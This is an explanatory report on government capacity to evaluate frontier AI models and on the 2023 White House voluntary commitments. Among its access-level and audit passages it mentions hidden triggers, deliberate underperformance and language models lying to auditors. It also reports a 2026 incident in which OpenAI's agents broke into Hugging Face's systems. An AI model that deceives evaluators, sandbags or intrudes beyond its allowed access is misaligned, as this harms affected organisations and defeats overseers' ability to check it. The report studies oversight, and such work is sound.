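# Government technical capacity and the voluntary AI commitments of 2023

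## What a government needs in order to check an AI model

A voluntary AI commitment is a company's public promise to a government that carries no penalty of its own if broken. In July 2023 the United States responded to a sudden advance in AI mainly by collecting such promises from leading developers, and in May 2024 other governments did the same at a summit in Seoul. One explanation is that governments could not have written or enforced rules because they had few evaluators, little computing power and no access of their own to the models. Whether that explanation holds depends partly on what it takes to check an AI model.

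The promises concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023, placed the frontier at models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). Lawmakers want something easier to measure, usually the computing power used in training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a compute threshold that rises over time so that it catches only a few systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, the state testing body, has also used training compute as a guide, but admits in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that this method could miss risky models.

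The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Michelle Donelan, then the British science secretary, called ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity" in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The worries included the speed of progress, dangerous abilities that can appear without warning, and how fast copies spread. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) counts about three months between ChatGPT and Alpaca, a cheap imitation from Stanford researchers. Almost all the testing took place inside the companies, and the UK government wrote in November 2023 that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results.

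### From choosing a risk to acting on a result

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and it starts with choosing a harm to study. The AI Security Institute looks at help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, effects on society, models that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. For each harm, its staff try to map which ability, in whose hands, would lead to what damage. States have an advantage over companies in this work because it takes specialists in weapons, crime or computer security, and often secret information about who might attack.

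The government then has to turn the pathway into a test. The cheapest kind is a set of questions, with another AI model grading the answers against an expert's marking scheme. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make the model fail or cause harm. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. A government needs skilled staff for all of this well before any model arrives. The AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours building its test suites, and it drafts its methods, and even its reports, in advance because the testing window is short.

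Such staff are expensive. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives base pay for senior technical roles of $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU's AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK institute. METR, a non-profit that tests models, offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles.

The tester also needs access to the model. Anyone can use a released product, but testing an early version or one without safeguards requires the developer's consent or a law that compels access, however much a government spends on salaries and computers. The AI Security Institute asks for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also asks to be able to switch safeguards off and train the model further, and to talk regularly with the developer's own testers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access in practice still depends on developers' discretion.

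Running the test takes time and computing power. In the AI Security Institute's scheme, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. A worrying result leads to one to two weeks of manual probing, and a serious one can lead to several weeks of expert red-teaming and uplift studies. The computing power a government must supply depends on its access to the model. If the developer hosts the model, most of the computation runs on the developer's machines. A tester who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, needs machines that can run the model and keep the weights secure. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. *Regulating AI Agents* found no clear plan for providing the EU's AI Office with computing power, and warned that commercial cloud services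 could be unsuitable for sensitive tests.

Someone then has to interpret the result. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the prompt, tool or extra training that brings it out. Testers compare scores with those of human experts, novices or earlier models, but these comparisons don't show how much more a determined user could get out of the model. The AI Security Institute considers the science of testing too young to certify a model as safe. Companies face the same difficulty, so a government could not solve it simply by hiring.

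Legal power matters most at the last step, acting on the result. A tester without it can advise the developer or warn ministers. The UK government said from the start that its institute was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for release decisions, and Araujo and colleagues found that the first American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers either. A law can stop short of a veto over releases. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists four duties that a state can impose: to notify the government before a large training run, to describe security measures, to report large data centres and cloud jobs, and to share the results of safety tests. A government with few evaluators of its own could impose all four, but it would struggle to tell whether the companies' test results were any good.

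### Levels of model access

Model access means what a tester may use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access by depth in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can learn | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | The public product only | How the model behaves for ordinary users | Safeguards hide abilities; usage limits shrink samples; findings come after release |
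| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or a version without safeguards | Dangerous abilities and ways round the safeguards, before release | No one can try every input; hidden triggers escape notice |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability of each next word; further training on the tester's data | Tighter estimates, and abilities that appear only after extra training | Developers fear leaks of design details |
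| White-box | All internal states, and the means to alter them | Behaviour that questioning alone misses, including deliberate underperformance | The risk of theft is greatest |

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run any analysis they like on the developer's system but cannot copy the weights. It also describes "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the model. Testers also need enough time, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had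 a week or less.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each one's level of access to the target model, number of queries and size. More queries and a larger auditor improved estimates of whether a classifier treated two groups differently, while deeper access hardly mattered. But auditors given only final predictions did no better than chance at detecting when a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input, regardless of their size or number of queries.

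The third task was to spot lies by four openly available language models. Scores ran from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Auditors with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, while those with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90. Even the best-equipped auditors fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on. The classifiers were tiny and the language models were not at the frontier, so the exact numbers will not carry over. Still, the pattern suggests that a government can buy staff and computing power to make up for missing access in some checks, but that these are a poor substitute when it needs to know whether the developer is being honest with the tester.

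This problem also arose after a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

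### The capacity explanation and its rivals

Technical capacity means a government's own evaluators, computing power and model access, as distinct from its legal powers. The capacity explanation is that governments relied on voluntary commitments in 2023 because they lacked this capacity. If it is right, officials at the time should have given this as their reason, governments with better evaluators should have imposed binding rules on developers sooner, and rules should have become more binding as testing teams grew. Evidence against it would include governments that legislated despite the same gaps, or that built strong testing teams and kept relying on voluntary commitments.

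Officials' own statements do not settle the matter. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given in October 2023, the British prime minister, Sunak (2023), said that Britain would not rush to regulate. His first reason was a point of principle, that his government favoured innovation. He then asked how, "in any case", anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He also said that the developers themselves did not always understand what their models could become capable of, which is a gap in the science more than in government. The same day, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected the premise that AI was too poorly understood to regulate. He said that years of research had already explained much of how AI works and mapped its main social and ethical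 risks. His point is stronger for familiar harms such as bias than for abilities that no one had yet measured.

A rival explanation is that governments lacked legal authority. An American president cannot set up a licensing system for AI unless a statute allows it. Legal advice from the time would support this explanation, as would measures that went exactly as far as existing statutes allowed. It would be weaker if the government had a suitable power in July 2023 and did not use it. The explanation also has to account for the executive order that President Biden signed that October, which imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. His administration evidently found authority for some binding duties within about three months, though this does not show that it had authority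 for all the others.

Governments may instead have preferred light rules. The best evidence would be a record of officials turning down binding measures that they had the power and staff to carry out. Evidence that officials pressed for a law while they collected promises would count against this explanation. President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is an example of such a preference. It has the National Security Agency decide, from classified tests of cyber abilities, which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had postponed it less than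 two weeks earlier out of concern for America's lead in AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a further voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. These arrangements reflect the preferences of a different administration three years later, so they cannot explain Biden's choice, but they do show that a government can have expert testers and still ask for promises. It is harder to say how voluntary the June arrangement is in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system, and the White House had still not published the framework in mid-October.

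The remaining possible explanation is speed, since companies can sign a promise within weeks, while a legislature may take years to pass a law. If speed was the reason, officials should have treated the promises as temporary and worked on a law to follow them. Years of promises with no serious attempt at a law would count against this explanation. It is hard to separate from the explanation about legal authority, because the lack of a statute matters most when a government is in a hurry. A useful test is whether officials would have used a suitable statute if they had already had one.

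A government's technical capacity bears more directly on what the 2023 commitments said than on why they were voluntary, though debate often merges the two questions. A government with no tests of its own cannot name the score at which a model becomes dangerous, so it will tend to ask companies to test themselves and report back. But a legislature can put the same request into a statute and attach a fine. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and the state doesn't need a testing laboratory to receive those reports. Trump's June 2026 order, by contrast, involves no compulsion, but only a government with skilled testers could carry it out. Evidence that weak capacity shaped the wording of the 2023 commitments therefore doesn't show that it also explains why they had no penalties.

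### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Release of GPT-4 |
| April 2023 | Announcement of the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; announcement of the UK and US institutes |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit and Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
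| August 2024 | Entry into force of the EU's AI Act |
| January 2025 | Revocation of Biden's order |
| February 2025 | New name for the UK institute: AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | New name for the US institute: CAISI |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| January 2026 | Entry into force of California's SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Trump's Executive Order 14409 |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face breach |
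| August 2026 | Deadline for the US voluntary testing framework |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six AI companies |
| Autumn 2026 | New name for the US institute: CAISSI |

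## What governments had in early 2023: evaluators, computing power and model access

### Evaluators

The technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. It was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and Hogarth wrote in its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) that the science department housing it had started with one frontier AI researcher among about 1,500 civil servants. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD in April to join. The count leaves out other parts of government, including the defence ministry and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Hogarth also had a reason to set it low, because he measured his own progress from it. But this department was in charge of AI policy, and ministers would have looked there for someone to explain what a test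 result meant.

The evidence for the United States is more scattered. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes a survey of where new AI PhDs in North America found work. In 2021, 65.4% went into industry, 28.2% into academia and 0.7% into government. The underlying chart counts 281 graduates across the three sectors, with 195 in industry and 84 in academia, which leaves two in government. The government share had hardly changed in five years.

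The figure of two covers only some of the people entering government. The survey includes Canada, and it leaves out staff without doctorates, contractors, and experienced researchers who join an agency in mid-career. The figure still shows how little the US government could count on universities to fill the gap. Most federal jobs are open only to citizens, and 68.6% of that year's new computer science PhDs were international students, which further reduced the pool of candidates.

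Federal agencies were also behind on AI work they had already been ordered to do. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, published in December 2022, assessed how far the government had carried out its own AI strategy and found mandates that agencies had not implemented. This finding does not directly measure skill in testing models, but it suggests that a binding instruction was not enough to get the work done.

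The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, was the obvious home for testing. In April 2023 the AI developer Anthropic lobbied Congress to give it more money. *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) proposed an extra $15 million a year and 22 more posts, which it described as doubling the agency's AI staff. That implies about 22 people for all of NIST's AI work, most of which had nothing to do with language models. According to Anthropic, NIST had last received all the AI posts it asked for in the 2020 budget round, which brought 12 new positions at the start of 2021, and staffing had been flat since early 2022. NIST's requests had also shrunk, from an extra $25 million for AI for 2021 to an extra $5 million for 2024. These figures are approximate because the budget documents sometimes combine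 AI with other programmes. Anthropic also had an interest in who would test its models.

NIST's failing buildings were a more urgent problem for the agency than AI. *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission* (Blatt, 2023) reported that 63% of its research buildings fell below the Commerce Department's standard. Technical staff lost between 10% and 40% of their productivity to leaks, power cuts and home-made repairs. Researchers in one electron microscopy laboratory spent 30% of their time cleaning it and shielding samples from dust. According to the National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023), NIST's risk office had ranked the buildings as the top risk to the agency's mission for at least five years.

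The poor state of NIST's buildings is weak evidence about its AI skill, since staff can test a chatbot under a leaking roof, but it is stronger evidence about its finances. The repair plan that Blatt described needed an extra $420 million to $550 million a year for 12 years, roughly 30 times what Anthropic wanted for AI. Congress had also just made NIST responsible for a large part of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law to revive American chipmaking. NIST's managers therefore had little to spare for a new field unless Congress paid for it.

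### Computing power

In early 2023, each government received an expert report describing a shortage of computing power. The American report came in January from a task force that Congress had set up to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computers and data. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) found that access to large-scale computing had become concentrated in big companies, rich universities and national laboratories. The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The first stage would serve 25,000 researchers and let up to 40 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The task force also wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters, or individual weights.

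The NAIRR Task Force designed its plan for scientists, students and small firms. It hoped they would research auditing and testing, among other things, but it specified that the test facilities were for early-stage research "rather than for the purpose of validating commercial products". Even if Congress had funded the whole plan immediately, the government would still not have had a laboratory for checking GPT-4.

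Britain had much less computing power. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), published in March, put the country's share of world computing capacity at 1.3% and found no British machine among the top 25. Researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 A100s, then a leading graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation. Meta had used 21,400 of them in 2022. One British system was fully booked for the next six months. The review's expert panel asked for at least 3,000 more top-grade chips immediately.

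Unlike the British government, the American government already owned very large supercomputers, although American academics were short of computing power. The Department of Energy's Frontier had 37,888 GPUs, according to the *UK Exascale Project Summary* (2023). It was more than 50 times as fast as Britain's national machine, ARCHER2, according to figures in *UK Exascale comes a big step closer*, from EPCC, Edinburgh University's supercomputing centre. The department's Perlmutter machine had another 6,000 A100 GPUs.

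How much of this would a tester have needed? A rough calculation gives the scale. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. Running the finished model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For a model with N parameters, D tokens of training text and T tokens of tests, the ratio of training to testing is:

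6ND ÷ 2NT = 3D ÷ T

The ratio of training to testing computation does not depend on the model's size, because both scale with it. OpenAI did not publish the training details of GPT-4, so this estimate uses round numbers for a model of that class, with 10 trillion tokens of training text and 2 × 10²⁵ operations in all. A test programme of 100,000 runs of 10,000 tokens each would total a billion tokens. On these assumptions, training takes 30,000 times as many operations as testing.

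Chips run less efficiently in testing than in training, because producing text one token at a time leaves much of the chip idle. Suppose that an A100 manages 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, about a third of its rated speed, and a tenth of that in testing. Training then needs about 56 million GPU-hours and testing about 18,500. The table applies these figures to the machines of the time, assuming that one job uses the whole machine. It treats Frontier's chips, which were of a different make, as equal to A100s.

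| Machine | GPUs | Time to train the model | Time to run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s open to British researchers | 1,000 at most | Over 6 years | 19 hours |
| Chips the British review asked for | 3,000 | 2 years | 6 hours |
| Perlmutter (US government) | 6,000 | 13 months | 3 hours |
| A100s used by Meta in 2022 | 21,400 | 15 weeks | 52 minutes |
| Frontier (US government) | 37,888 | 2 months | 29 minutes |

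The answer would be the same even if the assumptions were badly wrong. A test programme 100 times larger, with AI agents repeatedly attempting long tasks, would occupy the British chips for 11 weeks and Perlmutter for less than two weeks. Training the model further on a billion tokens, to see whether hidden abilities appear, would take about 5,600 GPU-hours, less than the original tests would take.

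Computing power therefore limited what Britain could build, but it was not what held back testing in either country. The British review's panel argued that without more of it the country lacked "the agency to steer the development of frontier AI". That is a fair point about building models or attracting the companies that build them, but a government can test a model without being able to make one. The shortage probably did more harm by driving away researchers whom a public testing team would later have to win back. The review mentions anecdotal evidence that a lack of chips was pushing AI researchers out of universities and out of the country, and the American task force described a similar drain from academia to a few rich companies.

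### Access to GPT-4 before its release

There is no public evidence that any government tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it in March 2023. A test could have been done in secret, but the known contacts between OpenAI and governments were not tests. In January 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, previewed the model at an off-the-record breakfast with members of Congress, according to the New York Times article *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*. He answered their questions and told them that the model had better security features. The presenter chooses what to show in such a demonstration, and the legislators could not have confirmed the security claim by watching it.

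One government, Iceland's, did get involved while GPT-4 was still in development. Its president and ministers had met Altman on a visit to the United States in spring 2022. According to the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic*, Icelandic became the first language other than English to feature in the model's development phase. OpenAI described the project as an effort to preserve the language with help from private industry. A small state with no leverage over OpenAI thus got involved early by asking, though for a purpose that suited the company and could not have delayed the release.

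OpenAI allowed some outside testing for dangerous abilities, including by the non-profit ARC Evals, so early access for testers was technically possible and acceptable to the company. Governments lacked an agreement or law entitling them to the same access, and a team to do the testing. Britain was the first to get a promise of access. By September 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had undertaken to give the Frontier AI Taskforce deep access to their models. British testers have since relied heavily on developers' cooperation, evaluating more than 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Developers' consent still matters in the United States, where the government's review of OpenAI's Astra model in 2026 was voluntary, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government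 scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

However, governments could have learned how to test models without early access to GPT-4. Stanford HAI (2024) counted 44.4% of the foundation models released in 2022 as open-source. Foundation models are general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and anyone with suitable computers could run the open ones. These were weaker than GPT-4, and testing them would not have established how dangerous it was. But a government team could have spent 2022 writing tests, trying them on open models and working out which scores were worrying. It would then have been ready to test GPT-4 as an ordinary customer soon after release, and could have made specific requests when it sought deeper access.

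### Ability or assignment

Hogarth's first progress report quotes two technology executives on government's shortcomings. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May 2023 that the technology was so complicated that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Altman suggested that the public sector had a "lack of will". Altman was talking about leading on innovation, not testing, but the distinction between ability and will applies to both. Schmidt's view implies that officials could not have evaluated a frontier model even if ordered to, while Altman's implies that governments had people with much of the necessary skill but had never assigned them the work.

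Much of the evidence favours the second view. NIST had for years run a testing programme for face recognition, in which developers submit their software and the agency measures how well it works. Anthropic proposed building the same thing for language models, with a voluntary, central test facility where developers could find risks before release and compare their systems with others. The company knew what such testing involved, and it estimated that the whole expansion would cost $15 million. NIST's experience would have carried over only in part, because a face-recognition test has a correct answer for every pair of photographs, whereas someone who tests a language model must first decide which of its many possible uses to worry about. NIST's habits of quality control and fair comparison would have helped with the measurement, but not with that decision.

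Other agencies knew a great deal about the harms. America's weapons laboratories employ people who understand nuclear weapons in detail and have long worked with the world's largest computers. The chief computational scientist at one of them, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, sat on the task force that planned the National AI Research Resource. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment ran its own computing system, with little or no outside access. Intelligence agencies such as GCHQ and America's National Security Agency had specialists in breaking into computers, who could judge the quality of a model's advice to hackers. The National Security Agency now has a formal role in testing models' cyber abilities under Trump's order of June 2026. This suggests that it was already a plausible choice in early 2023, although it has since had three years of hiring and practice.

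American civilian agencies also allocated $1.7 billion to AI research and development in 2022, 13.1% more than the year before, and the Defense Department requested $1.1 billion for unclassified AI research in 2023, according to IEEE Spectrum, which cited Stanford's AI Index. Neither figure is evidence that anyone was studying the dangers of language models, but they make it hard to argue that the federal government as a whole had no AI expertise.

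NIST's priorities at the time were consistent with this. On 13 June 2023, three months after the release of GPT-4, a senior AI official at NIST briefed the agency's advisory committee. The slides (Tabassi 2023, *VCAT Briefing*) cover a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, work on standards, a new research institute and international partnerships. They list benchmarks among the programme's general aims but mention no tests of language models. The British taskforce also had broader aims at first. It was to lead research on safety and help the country profit from the technology, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to oversee AI research*. Evaluation became its central task only over the following months.

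Hogarth's next steps are the best evidence for Schmidt's view. If Britain had merely failed to assign the work, he could have borrowed a team from GCHQ or the weapons establishment. He put GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, on his advisory board, together with a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security, but he recruited the people who would run the tests from outside government. The research director, Yarin Gal, came from Oxford and kept his post there, and other recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and non-profit safety groups. His choices imply that the security agencies understood the threats but had few people to spare who could evaluate a frontier language model.

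The Frontier AI Taskforce's second report went further, describing its staff as "the first team inside a G7 government" able to evaluate the risks of such models. Hogarth was promoting his own organisation, and he is unlikely to have known about every classified American project. But with senior intelligence officials on his board, he was well placed to know about British ones. If an American agency had a comparable team, it had no visible effect on the commitments the White House collected that July.

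Britain closed the gap quickly once it gave someone the job. In his first 11 weeks Hogarth raised the research team's combined experience of frontier AI from three years to more than 50, and by the second report it had reached 150. This measure exaggerates the progress, since a few senior recruits can add decades to it, but by May 2024 the team had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute. *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, in Computer Weekly, reports that the taskforce found persuading leading researchers to join its hardest problem, because AI companies could offer them pay, prestige and chances to learn. Britain overcame this with the prime minister's backing and a summit only weeks away, advantages that ordinary agencies seldom have.

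Schmidt was roughly right about the first half of 2023, but the problem did not have to last as long as he thought. Neither the American nor the British government had an identifiable team that could have tested GPT-4 properly that spring. But both had experts on the relevant harms, the American government had enormous computers, and Britain needed only about three months to assemble the beginnings of a team. The $15 million that Anthropic proposed for NIST was less than 1% of what American civilian agencies had put into AI research the year before. The lack of evaluators may well explain why the White House did not offer to run the tests itself in July 2023. But that lack resulted from earlier decisions about budgets and missions, so a full explanation of the reliance on promises has to include why Washington had not paid for a team.

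## What the companies promised the White House

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called the commitments "real" and "concrete", and added that managing AI's risks would also take new laws. The White House published the full text, after a statement by the administration, in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force.

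Much of the press coverage relied on a fact sheet rather than the commitments themselves. The fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reprints as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), is worded more broadly. In it, the companies promise to test "their AI systems" before release, but the commitments apply testing only to major releases of unusually powerful models. The companies also promise to make sure that users know when content is AI-generated, but the labelling in the commitments covers sound and images, not text.

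### The eight commitments

The first four columns of this table follow the White House text. The last is an assessment of what a check would have required.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Who would do the work | Who would see the result | What a government would have needed to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Detailed tests for major releases, with attention to weapons, cyber attacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias | The company, with some independent experts | The public, through a description of procedures in the company's reports | Evaluators of its own and access to the model before release |
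| 2. Information sharing | To set up or join a forum for safety standards, which "can" also pass on information about risks | The companies together | Forum members, and governments "as appropriate" | A seat in the forum, or a legal duty on companies to report |
| 3. Security of model weights | Access only for staff who need it, secure storage and a programme to detect insider threats | The company | Nobody outside the company | Computer security specialists and a right to inspect |
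| 4. Reports of flaws by outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes, or a place for AI in existing bug-bounty schemes | Outside researchers, with the company running the scheme | The company | An internet search to confirm that a scheme exists; company records to see what it found |
| 5. Marking AI-generated content | Watermarks or records of origin for sound and images, and a tool to recognise the company's own output | The company, with industry and standards bodies | Users | Staff to try to remove or forge the marks |
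| 6. Public reports | Safety tests, limitations, effects on society and results of adversarial testing for each significant release | The company | The public, except for dangerous-capability findings that would be irresponsible to publish | A reader to confirm that the report exists; evaluators and model access to confirm that it is accurate |
| 7. Research on societal risks | To give priority to research on bias and privacy, empower safety teams and protect children | The company | Nobody in particular | A definition of "enough", and staffing and budget records |
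| 8. Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and public education about AI | The company | Nobody in particular | A definition of "enough" |

The White House did not obtain model access for government testers, advance notice of releases or the right to see raw test results. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran Biden's AI policy, said in an interview that the commitments would help "industry and government develop the capacities" to make AI safe, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. None of the eight commitments would have directly built that capacity inside government. At most, officials could learn from the companies' reports and from whatever the forum chose to share.

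The first commitment also leaves out what happens after a bad test result. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies did not explain how red-teaming would affect a decision to release a model. They also noted that outside experts might get only an earlier version of the model, which could change before release. The administration wrote in its opening statement that companies have a duty to ensure their products are safe, but the list contains no promise to delay or withhold any model. A company could find that its model gave real help with a biological weapon, describe its testing procedures in a report, and release the model without breaking the first commitment as written.

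A government without tests of its own could hardly have specified which test result should stop a release, and the text calls the evaluation of models "an open area of scientific inquiry". But a lack of technical capacity explains only part of what the table shows. That lack matters most for the first and sixth commitments, which depend on the quality of the companies' tests. For the third, the US government already had security specialists in its intelligence agencies, but they had no right to inspect the companies. More expertise would not have helped with the seventh and eighth, because their wording sets no standard that a company could fail to meet.

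The commitments' vague wording made it hard to judge whether companies had kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to every signatory. Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 resulting questions and disagreed on about a quarter of them. The paper cites the ambiguity of the commitments as a core reason. For instance, one question was whether a company "protects children", which could refer to the images its model will generate or to the age of its users.

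The text names no auditor and sets no deadline or penalty. The companies were to start "immediately", but they had no date by which to finish a watermarking system or publish a first report. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would carry it out or hold the companies to account.

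A broken promise could still have had legal consequences. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC had already used this power against some companies that failed to keep public promises. Such a case would be much easier to make over a definite promise, such as running a bounty scheme, than over a vague one, such as "empowering" a safety team.

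### Which models the promises covered

Under a scope clause near the top of the list, where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Five of the eight commitments, those on red-teaming, weight security, reports of flaws, marking content and public reports, refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The other three are the least specific, so the clause narrows the promises that an outsider could have checked most easily.

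Most obviously, the clause excluded every model then on the market, so no company had to test GPT-4 again, publish more about it or tighten the security of its weights. It also excluded any later model that was no more powerful than GPT-4. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) collects comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. One of them, Tim Fist, thought that the promises would also not apply to specialised tools without GPT-4's breadth. His colleague Caleb Withers described how scientists had reversed the aim of an AI tool for discovering medicines and found thousands of potential chemical weapons. On Fist's reading, a company could release a tool like that without doing any of the promised tests.

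In August 2023 US Senator Mark Warner wrote to the seven companies about the same gap. Warner (2023) called the commitments an important improvement, but argued that less capable models could "produce the most frequent examples of misuse" because more people used them. He asked the companies to extend all the commitments to those models. He also worried about open-source models.

Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model in the week of the announcement. According to Paul Scharre of CNAS, a version without safeguards appeared online within a day. He called the treatment of open release "a gaping hole". In the third commitment, the companies promised to protect "unreleased" weights from theft and accidental leaks, so a company that publishes its weights on purpose does not break it, even if the commitments cover the model. Ee and O'Brien observed that the signatories disagreed about open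 release, which probably explains why the text does not settle the matter.

The scope clause is also hard to apply. It gives no measure of "overall more powerful", such as a test score or an amount of training computation, and it does not specify who decides, so each company could decide for itself whether a model counted. The word "current" also has two possible meanings. If it refers to July 2023, the promises would in time cover nearly every serious new model, because the whole industry would pass GPT-4. If it refers to the time of each new model's release, they cover only a model that beats everything already released, and a company that always came second would never have to test, secure or report on anything. Davis Wright Tremaine took the commitments to cover "the next generation" of models, which fits the first meaning better.

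### What was new in July 2023

White House officials acknowledged to KTVZ that some of the companies were already doing some of what they had promised. The law firm Slaughter and May made the same point about testing in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. It added that several companies already published some information about their models and withheld the rest for competitive and safety reasons. The firm doubted that the promises would make them disclose more. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described all the commitments except watermarking as relatively easy to fulfil.

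Companies also had their own reasons to keep some of the promises. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, Fist wrote, so a developer would want to protect the weights anyway. A company can meet the fourth commitment by adding its AI products to a bug-bounty scheme it already runs. The work on cancer and climate change under the eighth commitment was good publicity and potentially good business.

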